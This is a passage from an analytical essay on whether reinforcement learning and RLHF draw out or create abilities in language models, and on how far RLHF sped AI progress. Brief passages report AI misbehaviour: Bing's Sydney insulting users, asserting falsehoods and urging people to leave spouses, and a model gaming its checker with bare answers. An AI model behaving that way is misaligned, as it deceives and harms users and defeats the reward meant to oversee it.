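Cai and colleagues calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures. If each of G answers is independently correct with probability p, the chance is

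1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

| Success rate per answer | Chance that a group of 8 gives a signal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 57% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 99 in 100 | 7.7% |

This helps explain what Yue and colleagues found. Their 450-step run sampled eight answers to each of 128 problems per step, or about 461,000 answers in all, which is roughly 230 per training problem. If the base model solved a problem once in a thousand tries, training would probably never have sampled a correct solution to it, unless practice on other problems had made one more likely. So a base model given 256 samples per problem has about as many chances to find a solution as the training run did.

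Longer training on less familiar tasks can give a different result. ProRL, a method that Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia published in 2025, prolongs reinforcement learning on a diverse set of tasks. It also periodically resets the reference model used for the KL penalty, which lets the trained model move further from its starting point, much as repeated rounds of RLHF would. On some tasks, the starting model produced no correct answer no matter how many samples the researchers drew, while the trained model succeeded every time. They concluded that reinforcement learning can find solutions that are absent from the base model if training runs long enough and the tasks are new enough.

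No finite number of failures shows that a success rate is zero. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. But a rise from 1% or less to 100% is a large change, and it counts as creating a capability if the starting model really fails on every sample in the budget. We can conclude less about pretraining from this result, because ProRL's starting model was a small Qwen model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It is also unclear how training got started on tasks with no successes. Most likely, the model first improved on easier or related tasks until it began to succeed on the hard ones.

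Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum to do this deliberately. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times and sorted them by how many attempts the model needed. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the whole process twice. Pass@256, averaged across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics tests, rose by 9.8 points, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by half a point.

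The curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had left unsolved after 256 samples. They also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved, so the number unsolved fell by 188, to 350. Some of these changes must be luck, because a model that solves a problem three times in a thousand has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 54% chance of solving it at least once in a second batch.

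The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas, so this isn't evidence for reinforcement learning alone. Cai and colleagues compare the curriculum only with the starting models and plain RLVR, so their results don't show how much the fine-tuning alone would have achieved. Their starting scores are also surprisingly low. They report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME problems from 2024 or 2025 on the first try, while Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% in each year for the base version of that model. Cai and colleagues' test settings may have understated what the starting models could do, in which case part of the gain is elicitation.

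### What the extra marks consist of

Two studies from 2026 try to divide the gain into parts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated correct answers from correctly presented ones. The reward required the answer to appear in a particular wrapper, such as a box. After short training, the share of a small Qwen model's answers that were both correct and properly wrapped rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of wrapper rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%.

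They could produce much the same effect without further training. They identified features in the model's internal activity that reinforcement learning had strengthened, most of them related to line breaks, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step. Adding those features to the original model's activity raised its score with the wrapper to 19.2%.

Du and colleagues then looked at problems that reinforcement learning seemed to have taught a model to solve. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got them right after training. The researchers sampled the base model 64 times on each of these problems.

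| Samples from the untrained model | Share of the 29 problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 64 | 100% |

The model could solve all 29 problems before reinforcement learning. Nearly a quarter of its single attempts were correct, so the problems weren't especially hard for it, and the result is weak evidence about problems at the edge of a model's ability.

Worked examples in the prompt could also replace much of the training, but less of it on hard problems. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, they raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost all the way to the trained model's 76.0%. On the competition problems in MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's 61.4%.

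The model also seemed to reason better with longer training. After 2,000 further steps, its accuracy ignoring the wrapper had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which Du and colleagues call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. They may be right, but the confidence intervals elsewhere in their results imply a test of about 120 problems. If this test was the same size, the gain is 13 problems, a little under two standard errors.

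Zhang and colleagues measured how many of a base model's tokens must be replaced with a trained model's to match the trained model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model generate each answer, but used the trained model's token wherever its first choice differed from the base model's. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain.

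The answers were about 6,200 tokens long, so 4% means around 250 borrowed tokens in each, though the paper's title calls these "a few decisions". Some of the gain came from the opening word, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments with cues. Starting with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%. The later choices added another 5.2 points, and simple rules could not reproduce them. Forcing the model to write "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%, even though the trained model writes "Wait" often.

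This is a weaker form of elicitation than finding a good opening. The base model could do nearly all of the work, but it needed the trained model to redirect it, differently in each answer. The training also differed from simply making the base model favour its most likely answers. Zhang and colleagues tried that directly by sampling texts in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability. This recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for three models, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. The model must have learned something from the reward about which of its unlikely choices were good.

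Their results at large k also complicate the idea that reinforcement learning narrows a model. After 256 samples, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, which is significantly better than the trained model but just short of a statistically significant lead over the base model. So the trained model's choices may help with problems that neither model solves alone, even if training also made its answers less varied.

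### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

The model that reinforcement learning starts from also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. They applied reinforcement learning directly to some copies and after supervised fine-tuning to others.

Reinforcement learning raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, although some runs on such early checkpoints failed to improve. It raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model, but when it followed supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems, it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing others had attributed to reinforcement learning comes from the fine-tuning before it.

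That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics models that had no supervised fine-tuning. The two studies also tested different ranges of k. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model still led by more than eight points at k = 64 and lost its lead only at 256. A test that stops at 32 samples could miss the point where the base model catches up. Judged at up to 32 samples, direct reinforcement learning did create capability in Bansal and colleagues' models, but it might not if more samples were allowed.

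Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could do. On the harder MATH problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the pretraining data substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning, while a model four times as large started higher but gained no more. The base model's pass@k was also a good predictor of its performance after training. These results suggest that reinforcement learning builds on what pretraining supplies, even when it takes the model further.

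### The share of compute

OpenAI argued that InstructGPT's training could teach the model little because it used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. That argument no longer applies to the leading reasoning models. Lambert estimated the share for DeepSeek R1 at about 5%, and DeepSeek put the post-training of its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, at more than 10% of pretraining compute. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

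The argument's premise is therefore out of date, but a larger share of compute doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to write answers, and a checker that marks each one right or wrong provides at most one bit of information per answer. Answers from Zhang and colleagues' trained model averaged about 6,500 tokens, and a pretraining text of that length would give a model about 6,500 predictions to learn from. The share of compute therefore overstates how much new information a model receives. It better reflects how much the model practices, which can build skill without much outside information.

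More training also doesn't guarantee that a model can solve a wider range of problems. Yue and colleagues' model became steadily more accurate over 450 steps, while its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The amount of compute matters less than whether the model trains on problems where it can find new solutions.

### What games show

Game-playing programs show that reinforcement learning can create ability. AlphaGo Zero and DeepMind's Atari programs had no earlier skill to elicit.

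Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models are different. First, a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, thousands of times in one answer. Reinforcement learning from a random start would almost never find a correct proof. Second, language models start from pretraining, which Yue and colleagues call a "double-edged sword". It solves the first problem by making sensible attempts likely, but it also keeps most attempts close to what the model already knows.

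Self-play has a further advantage, which follows from Cai and colleagues' formula. A group of attempts is most likely to give a training signal when the success rate is one half. A program that plays against an equally strong copy of itself wins about half of its games, whether it is a beginner or better than any human. Its opponent improves along with it, so the difficulty stays right without anyone designing a curriculum. By contrast, as a model improves on a fixed set of mathematics problems, it solves the easy ones every time and still fails the hardest every time, and it learns nothing from either.

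### Whether RLHF meets the conditions

Reinforcement learning is most likely to create an ability when training can find at least partial successes, when the reward stays accurate as the model improves, and when the model gets enough varied practice to build on what it finds. Preference-based RLHF does well on the first condition because it can reward partial success. A reward model can give eight bad answers eight different scores, so training can move the model towards the least bad, whereas a right-or-wrong checker would give all eight a zero. Human comparisons taught the simulated robot to do a backflip in this gradual way.

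The accuracy of the reward is a more serious problem. Checkers have weaknesses too. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the model learned to give bare answers, so its responses to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. But Gao and colleagues found that training a language model too long against a reward model makes the language model worse at the task. The labels also limit training on difficult work, since people can't reliably reward the better of two proofs if they can't tell which one is right.

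InstructGPT also trained on few sampled answers compared with the models in these experiments. OpenAI sampled about eight answers to each prompt, compared with about 230 per problem in Yue and colleagues' longest run. Most prompts were ordinary requests, close to material in GPT-3's training data. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and Bansal and colleagues found that training in this order sharpened a model rather than widening its range. InstructGPT could still have gained the ability to finish some long tasks through small improvements at each step, but it was unlikely to discover a method that GPT-3 would almost never have used. Such a discovery would be much more likely over many rounds of RLHF, with fresh comparisons each time from people able to judge the new answers.

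## Whether unlocking an ability counts as capabilities work

"Capabilities work" is research whose main effect is to make AI systems more able, or to speed up progress towards more able ones. People who worry about advanced AI tend to use the phrase as a criticism, and some of them apply it to RLHF even though RLHF came out of alignment research. The dispute about elicitation can look as if it would settle whether they are right. A defender of RLHF could argue like this:

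1. RLHF only makes a model's existing abilities easier to use.
2. Work that only makes existing abilities easier to use is not capabilities work.
3. Therefore RLHF is not capabilities work.

A critic can turn the argument round:

1. RLHF gives models abilities they did not have.
2. Work that gives models new abilities is capabilities work.
3. Therefore RLHF is capabilities work.

In both arguments, the conclusion follows from the premises. The evidence from exams, prompts and small fine-tuning runs concerns only what RLHF did to the model. It mostly favours the defender, though long tasks may be an exception, because small gains at each step can add up to a new ability. But each argument also needs a premise about what counts as capabilities work, and neither premise is true as stated.

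### Where both arguments go wrong

Making an existing ability easier to use can be capabilities work, because it increases what people can do with the model even if the model learns nothing new. Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" to prompts more than tripled PaLM's accuracy on school mathematics problems without changing its weights. This is a clear case of elicitation, yet few people would call it safety research.

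A developer can also give a model a new ability that critics of capabilities work wouldn't object to. For example, a model that learns the opening hours of a village museum can answer a question it couldn't answer before. The ability to spot sabotage in another model's code is more serious, but it mainly helps people who are trying to keep AI under control.

Both sides can revise their premises. The critic could say that only new *general* abilities count, and would then have to show that RLHF added some. The defender could say that elicitation is harmless unless it speeds up the field, and would then have to show that RLHF didn't speed it up. With either revision, knowing whether RLHF added abilities or elicited them is no longer enough to settle the dispute.

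### Best performance, ordinary use and the pace of progress

Part of the trouble is that "capabilities work" has at least three meanings, and RLHF fits some of them much better than others.

Capabilities work can mean work that raises the best performance anyone can get from a model within a stated limit on prompting, sampling and light training. RLHF hardly counts under this definition. It left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged, and many of InstructGPT's scores on standard tests fell.

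Capabilities work can also mean work that makes a model more useful to people who type a plain request. By that definition, RLHF is one of the clearest examples, since labellers strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's.

"Capabilities work" can also mean work that makes more powerful systems arrive sooner, through revenue, investment, new recruits or better research tools. Testing InstructGPT can't show whether RLHF did this, because the answer depends on how companies and investors responded.

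The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Speeds progress towards more powerful AI | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an ability | Training that teaches a model to design better AI chips | Teaching a model a museum's opening hours |
| Elicits an ability | Tuning that turns a base model into a hugely popular product | Fine-tuning a model in private to find out what it can do |

All four combinations are possible, so knowing that RLHF belongs in the bottom row isn't enough to determine its column, which is what people who fear advanced AI mostly care about.

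### Side effects of safety research

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to judging whether research lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, defines a "capabilities externality" as a rise in general capabilities that comes with an improvement in some measure of safety. This is the side effect that worries critics of RLHF. General capabilities here include accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. If a technique raises both general capabilities and the safety measure, its overall effect on safety is unclear, because a more capable model may avoid accidents but can also do more damage.

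They count training on people's preferences as a likely source. They argue that when the preferences concern tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, the training can amount to making the model smarter in general, because users prefer smarter models. This is plausible, since a labeller who sees one program that runs and another that crashes will choose the one that runs, and the reward model doesn't separate better behaviour from better programming.

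Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers measure how their techniques affect general capabilities as well as safety. RLHF does better on this check than you would expect from their argument. InstructGPT scored much higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, but mostly lower on reading and translation.

But the result of the check depends on the prompt. RLHF raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models only when the prompt contained no examples, so a researcher would report a capabilities externality only if they tested the models that way. Researchers therefore can't apply the advice until they choose whether to measure a model's performance in ordinary use or its best performance.

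In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, looked for a similar overlap across 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score. They then compared the models' ranking by that score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks, using a correlation that runs from −100% for opposite rankings to 100% for identical ones.

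Benchmarks of human preference correlated strongly with general ability, at 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. TruthfulQA's correlation with general ability was 81.2%. Resistance to sycophancy correlated negatively, at −66.8%, so more able models were more inclined to repeat a user's opinion back.

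Ren and colleagues conclude that a company could train a bigger model, see its alignment scores rise, and present this as progress on safety. They dismiss the reply that alignment concerns "aimability", meaning how readily people can direct a model, rather than what the model can do. They write that many such distinctions make no difference in their data.

But a correlation across models can't show what happens when a developer applies RLHF to one of them. Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, although the smaller model knew much less, so a technique can raise preference scores without raising general ability. *Safetywashing* is good evidence that a high preference score doesn't prove a safety advance, but it doesn't show that RLHF is capabilities work, because research can advance neither safety nor capabilities.

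### A price in pretraining compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put a price on techniques like RLHF. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with compute C and then uses some technique to raise its score on a test. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is

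C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that test as five times the pretraining would have.

For InstructGPT, they estimate a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on a few other tests, including TruthfulQA, and none on many others. They estimate that the fine-tuning used about 0.3% of GPT-3's pretraining compute. OpenAI's own figures come to nearly 2%, which is still a very small share.

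The figure of 3,900 comes from multiplying the results of two comparisons based on labellers' preferences. Supervised fine-tuning improved on a prompted GPT-3 more than making the model 30 times larger did, and RLHF then improved on the fine-tuned model more than making it 130 times larger did. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so compute rises in proportion to size. Davidson and colleagues call the result overly optimistic because RLHF had trained the model to satisfy these same preferences. They also doubt that gains from separate techniques can simply be multiplied.

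GPT-3's prompt alone scores more than 130 by the same method, but nobody would say that a few lines of text contained a hundredfold increase in ability. The method therefore measures usefulness on a test, whatever its source.

A huge gain, measured in equivalent compute, can also mean that pretraining is a poor way to raise a particular score. If a technique adds 4 points and every tenfold increase in compute adds 10, the technique is equivalent to 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the compute. If a tenfold increase adds only 1 point, the same 4 points are equivalent to 10^4, or 10,000, times the compute. Bigger base models know much more but are only a little better at treating a plain request as something to carry out, so one would expect a very large compute-equivalent gain for instruction following.

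These estimates fit the idea that RLHF transformed ordinary use but did little for models' best performance. They don't measure the pace of progress, but they suggest that companies will want to use RLHF, since it can make a model far more useful for 2% more compute. RLHF is more likely to make a bigger model a better investment than to make companies feel less need for one, because in Anthropic's experiments it lowered the scores of small models but not of large ones.

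### What other people do with it

Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, argues that whether research helps or harms depends on what everyone else will do with it. He compares AI research to the technology tree in a strategy game, in which each discovery makes others easier to reach. Some branches lead to safe superintelligent AI and others to unsafe versions, and the hastiest researchers start building whichever becomes possible first. A discovery is good if it raises the chance that the safe version comes first. On this view, it matters little whether RLHF uncovers an old ability or adds a new one if the same discoveries become easier to reach either way.

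Steiner calls RLHF the "poster child" of alignment research that other people want to use. He thinks it is also the best example for people who find such use acceptable, because most users apply it as originally intended, to get complicated human preferences into an AI. In his view, alignment is a type of capability, since a brilliant system that doesn't do what its owner wants is useless. He accepts that this makes the overlap between alignment and capabilities work less threatening, but he thinks some danger remains. If alignment research makes large models and planning systems more valuable, companies may be able to build unsafe ones before anyone understands how to build safe ones.

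He worries more about enabling something new than about making existing products 5% better. AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subtasks and hands them to a GPT model, may be an example. It relies on the model to do each subtask faithfully, so a technique meant to make models obedient also became useful for building agents.

Steiner argues that a few safety researchers could speed up a field of hundreds of thousands, because very few of those people work on a given problem with superintelligent AI in mind. For a topic such as robustness to unusual inputs, he guesses that the effective number is about ten. The history of RLHF partly supports his point, because people worked on it for the sake of alignment before it was commercially important.

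*Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a short LessWrong post, counts RLHF as both alignment and capabilities work and compares its effects on each. The post objects that RLHF helps a lot with the kind of alignment a commercial product needs but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, so RLHF adds too little safety to justify the acceleration it causes. Comparing these effects is more useful than arguing over whether to label RLHF capabilities work. But a ratio doesn't show how large the effects are. Research that brings dangerous AI forward by an hour and has no safety benefit has the worst possible ratio but does almost no harm.

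### The overhang

Paul Christiano, lead author of the paper in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips, worked on RLHF at OpenAI and left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defends that work. He argues partly that RLHF had little commercial effect, which others disputed after ChatGPT's success with investors. He also makes two points that don't depend on the size of that effect.

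One argument is that RLHF doesn't seem to increase "the kind of capabilities that are directly relevant to risk". It makes AI systems more useful, which affects risk only indirectly. He compares avoiding RLHF to lobbying against a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

An experiment by METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes this harder to accept. METR wrote a simple program that let GPT-4 run commands on a computer, and gave it 195 tasks, such as building a small web server or repairing a broken one. The base model, with an example of how to act in its prompt, succeeded on 5% of the tasks (± 2). The post-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (± 6). This improvement was about as large as the one METR got by switching its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

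The tasks were not chosen to be dangerous, and METR spent only a day or two improving the base model's prompt. OpenAI's post-training also involved more than training on preferences, so RLHF in the narrow sense may explain only part of the improvement. Still, acting independently over many steps is one of the abilities that would make an AI system hard to control, and post-training made GPT-4 much better at it in practice.

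Christiano's other point concerns an overhang, meaning ability that a system already has but people have not yet noticed or used. He argues that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, because researchers cannot study problems such as deception in a realistic form until then. An abrupt catch-up would leave less time for that work. He thinks these effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down.

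This argument relies on the elicitation view. If RLHF created the abilities, base models in a world without RLHF would have had fewer hidden abilities for people to discover, though RLHF would still have been an untried training method.

A critic can reply that a delay could still be worth having if an overhang removes most, but not all, of its benefits. In an invented example, the world with RLHF gets 36 months of weak systems and then 24 months of nearly dangerous ones. Without RLHF, the early period lasts 45 months and the catch-up shortens the later one to 18, so dangerous systems arrive after 63 months instead of 60. Safety researchers gain nine early months and lose six late ones, which leaves them better off unless a late month is worth more than one and a half early months.

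Christiano would presumably say that a late month is worth far more. That is convincing for experiments on deceptive models, which nobody can run until such models exist, but less so for work that takes years whatever the models are like, such as training researchers, passing laws and negotiating treaties.

The overhang might also have been small. Christiano says that imitating good examples works nearly as well as RLHF. If so, developers would soon have found most of what GPT-3 could do without RLHF. This weakens his argument, but it weakens the case against RLHF just as much, because avoiding RLHF would have delayed very little.

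Another defence is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject this because many neglected safety problems don't require such systems, and the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Christiano's case for RLHF is more specific. He thinks researchers learn more about how RLHF fails by building it than by arguing about it, and that people won't take its speculative failures seriously until someone has made the basic version work. If the rest of the field would have advanced capabilities anyway, it would probably have developed RLHF too, which limits how much harm the early work could have done.

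### Testing and release

If RLHF mostly elicits existing abilities, a dangerous ability may already be present in the base model's weights. Someone who tests only the base model could easily miss it. In METR's experiment, the base version of GPT-4 had a sixth of the tuned version's success rate.

Evaluators have adjusted their methods accordingly. METR's (2024) guidelines recommend giving a model at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent before testing it. Testers should then sort the remaining failures into "spurious" and "real" ones. METR calls a failure spurious if the model refuses on ethical grounds, or submits an answer without checking it despite having time left, because a little training would probably fix the problem. The tester should fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. A failure is real if the model misunderstands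 a difficult technical concept. The tester should try to train away such failures on practice tasks, but still count them as failures in the final test.

METR's advice to testers divides a model's failures roughly along the line between eliciting an ability and creating one, in a way testers can apply. METR describes the advice as informed guesswork and has not confirmed by experiment that failures divide so neatly. Testers who follow it also do much of what a product team does, so if drawing out an ability always counted as capabilities work, safety testing would count too.

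Davidson and colleagues add that a test result is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone may later find a better technique. They suggest a safety buffer, so that a developer takes precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold as reached if it passed half the tasks.

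Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model. Suitable methods include fine-tuning and prompt engineering, and the effort must match what people who might misuse the model could manage. Companies don't have to sign. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the European Commission could enforce from 2 August 2026.

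The budget needs to be largest for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't control how other people tune them. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might, to see whether it would cross the danger thresholds in the company's safety policy. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. A release decision like this depends mainly on whether an attacker could afford the training, and much less on whether that training would add a dangerous ability or elicit one.

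The distinction matters more for deciding whom to regulate. Few companies can afford to pretrain a leading model; Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million in computing costs for GPT-4. If dangerous abilities come from pretraining, rules for those few companies cover the source, provided that testers draw the abilities out. If cheap post-training can create dangerous abilities, such rules would miss the much larger group of people who can afford it, since fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pretraining.

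## How much RLHF sped up AI progress

If RLHF mostly drew out abilities that base models already had, developers might have drawn them out some other way. How much RLHF sped up AI progress then depends on how much later that would have happened and how much companies' spending changed in the meantime. In early 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano argued about this with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

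Christiano's post played down the commercial value of RLHF, and Habryka was confused that anyone could still do so after ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of that.

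Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove a bottleneck to selling language models. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that developers couldn't control them well enough, for example to stop them making controversial remarks. He also thought RLHF offered finer control than supervised examples. He recalled Christiano answering that if RLHF were so valuable, people focused on capabilities would already be working on it. ChatGPT's success is good evidence against that reasoning. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that even OpenAI had few expectations for ChatGPT, so a company could overlook the value of its own technique.

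### What else made ChatGPT popular

Christiano replied that RLHF was far from the only difference. ChatGPT's base model, GPT-3.5, was considerably better than GPT-3. OpenAI's earlier models were mainly for developers, but it had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public and made it much easier to try. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, so a free chatbot shocked them. He thought a model trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

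OpenAI's staff similarly told Heaven that ChatGPT differed little from its predecessors in raw capability, and credited its conversational training data and its accessibility. That fits the elicitation view but leaves RLHF's contribution unclear, because OpenAI used the conversational data for supervised fine-tuning and then trained the model further with RLHF.

Christiano also expected the public to catch up soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Some of ChatGPT's team would have preferred to wait for GPT-4. Techyes (2024) reports that it was already in development and that the team debated whether to launch on it. The team also considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, until John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, argued for keeping the focus broad.

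GPT-4 came out about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on its own, releasing ChatGPT first brought that excitement forward by at most 15 weeks. RLHF could have had a larger effect than that, because if nobody had developed it, GPT-4 would have lacked it too.

### The difference that PPO made

Two models that OpenAI sold to developers seemed to offer a cleaner comparison. OpenAI built both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on the GPT-3.5 base, but used only supervised fine-tuning for the first and added PPO for the second. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons suggesting that 003 was a real but modest improvement over 002.

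The commenters' experiences varied. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, found that the big improvement came between the original GPT-3 and 002, before any PPO. The base model needed careful prompting and often fell into repetition, while 002 usually at least attempted the task. Another had run small Turing tests on 002, which did not impress, and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. A third thought ChatGPT was about as good as 003, but more annoying.

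The two models may have differed in more than PPO. OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available, so models trained with the same method could still differ in their data. Commenters also noted that 003 might have benefited from some other new technique, and that ChatGPT seemed to remember more of a conversation, which has nothing to do with RLHF. These differences would make PPO look more useful than it was.

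But the supervised model, 002, had also learned from human ratings. People had scored its outputs, and OpenAI trained it to imitate the best ones. One commenter called this a type of reinforcement learning, and another wondered whether some of those outputs had come from models trained with PPO. So we can't tell from 002 what OpenAI would have built if nobody had worked on learning from human feedback. Comparing it with 003 shows, at most, how much PPO added once a developer was already collecting ratings.

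An average score may also not reflect what matters commercially. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in the thread that a small difference in accuracy on ordinary tests is a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. Suppose two models give good answers 95% and 96% of the time, but the first gives an appalling answer once in 1,000 conversations and the second once in 100,000. With a million conversations a day, the first produces 1,000 appalling answers and the second ten. An ordinary user could hardly tell the two models apart, but a large company might sell only the second.

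Another commenter guessed that RLHF does relatively little to improve good answers and more to prevent bad ones. This guess is compatible with both Christiano's impression of 002 and 003 and Habryka's claim about a commercial bottleneck. How much preventing bad answers matters depends on the use, and it matters little to someone who asks for five drafts and keeps the best one.

### Bing as a test

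In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted users, insisted on false claims and tried to persuade some people to leave their spouses. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had fine-tuned an early version of GPT-4 on sample dialogues without RLHF, because RLHF is difficult to set up and the company was in a hurry to compete with ChatGPT. One sign of this was that Sydney sometimes got stuck repeating itself, as base models do.

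Habryka took this as a natural experiment. If Gwern was right, Microsoft had used the next best method for a few months and ended up with a product Habryka called "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix it with RLHF.

A commenter in the thread accepted Gwern's account but not Habryka's conclusion, arguing that Microsoft had simply done its supervised training badly. The commenter said that text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA, which were trained without RLHF, did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone.

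Some of what has since come out about Sydney supports Gwern. Microsoft confirmed in March that the new Bing had run on an early version of GPT-4 since its launch (Fortune, 2023). The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching with a version of GPT-4 that needed more training. Roach, who covered that report for Digital Trends, thought OpenAI had been proved right, since Microsoft soon limited the number of replies in a session and relaxed the limit only as it refined the model. The warning is consistent with the model lacking RLHF, but "more training" could mean several things.

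It is still unclear whether Microsoft used RLHF before the launch. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote on Twitter at the start of March that its new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". So Microsoft was using RLHF within weeks of the launch, much as Habryka had predicted, and the condition for his bet probably never held. The *New Yorker* later described hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, but did not make clear whether this happened before or after the launch.

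Some of the trouble also started before the rush to compete with ChatGPT. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). Fortune could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Parakhin has said that the first versions used an older Microsoft model, so GPT-4 may not have written those words.

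There are other possible explanations for Sydney's behaviour. An essay in Communications of the ACM suggested that Microsoft might have tried, without success, to apply an existing RLHF model to a newer language model. In that case, Sydney was a failure of RLHF, not a result of its absence. Sydney also read live search results, which soon included articles about its own strange behaviour. Part of its character was intentional. According to the notes to Latent Space's *Shopify’s AI Phase Transition*, a 2026 interview with Parakhin, he deliberately shaped Sydney's personality.

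The two products differed in so many ways that Bing is weak evidence of how much RLHF contributed. It does suggest that a company under pressure might release an unreliable chatbot rather than wait for a better one. That makes it less likely that chatbots would have stayed off the market without RLHF, although they might have been less popular.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano first objected that $10 billion was far too much to credit to one product, because if people made similar claims for GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and everything else that mattered, the total would be many times the actual variation in AI investment.

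Habryka then explained how he got his figure. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, including what large companies spend internally. He thought this could easily be 50% higher or lower in a given year, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. That leaves $50–125 billion for products to explain:

$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion

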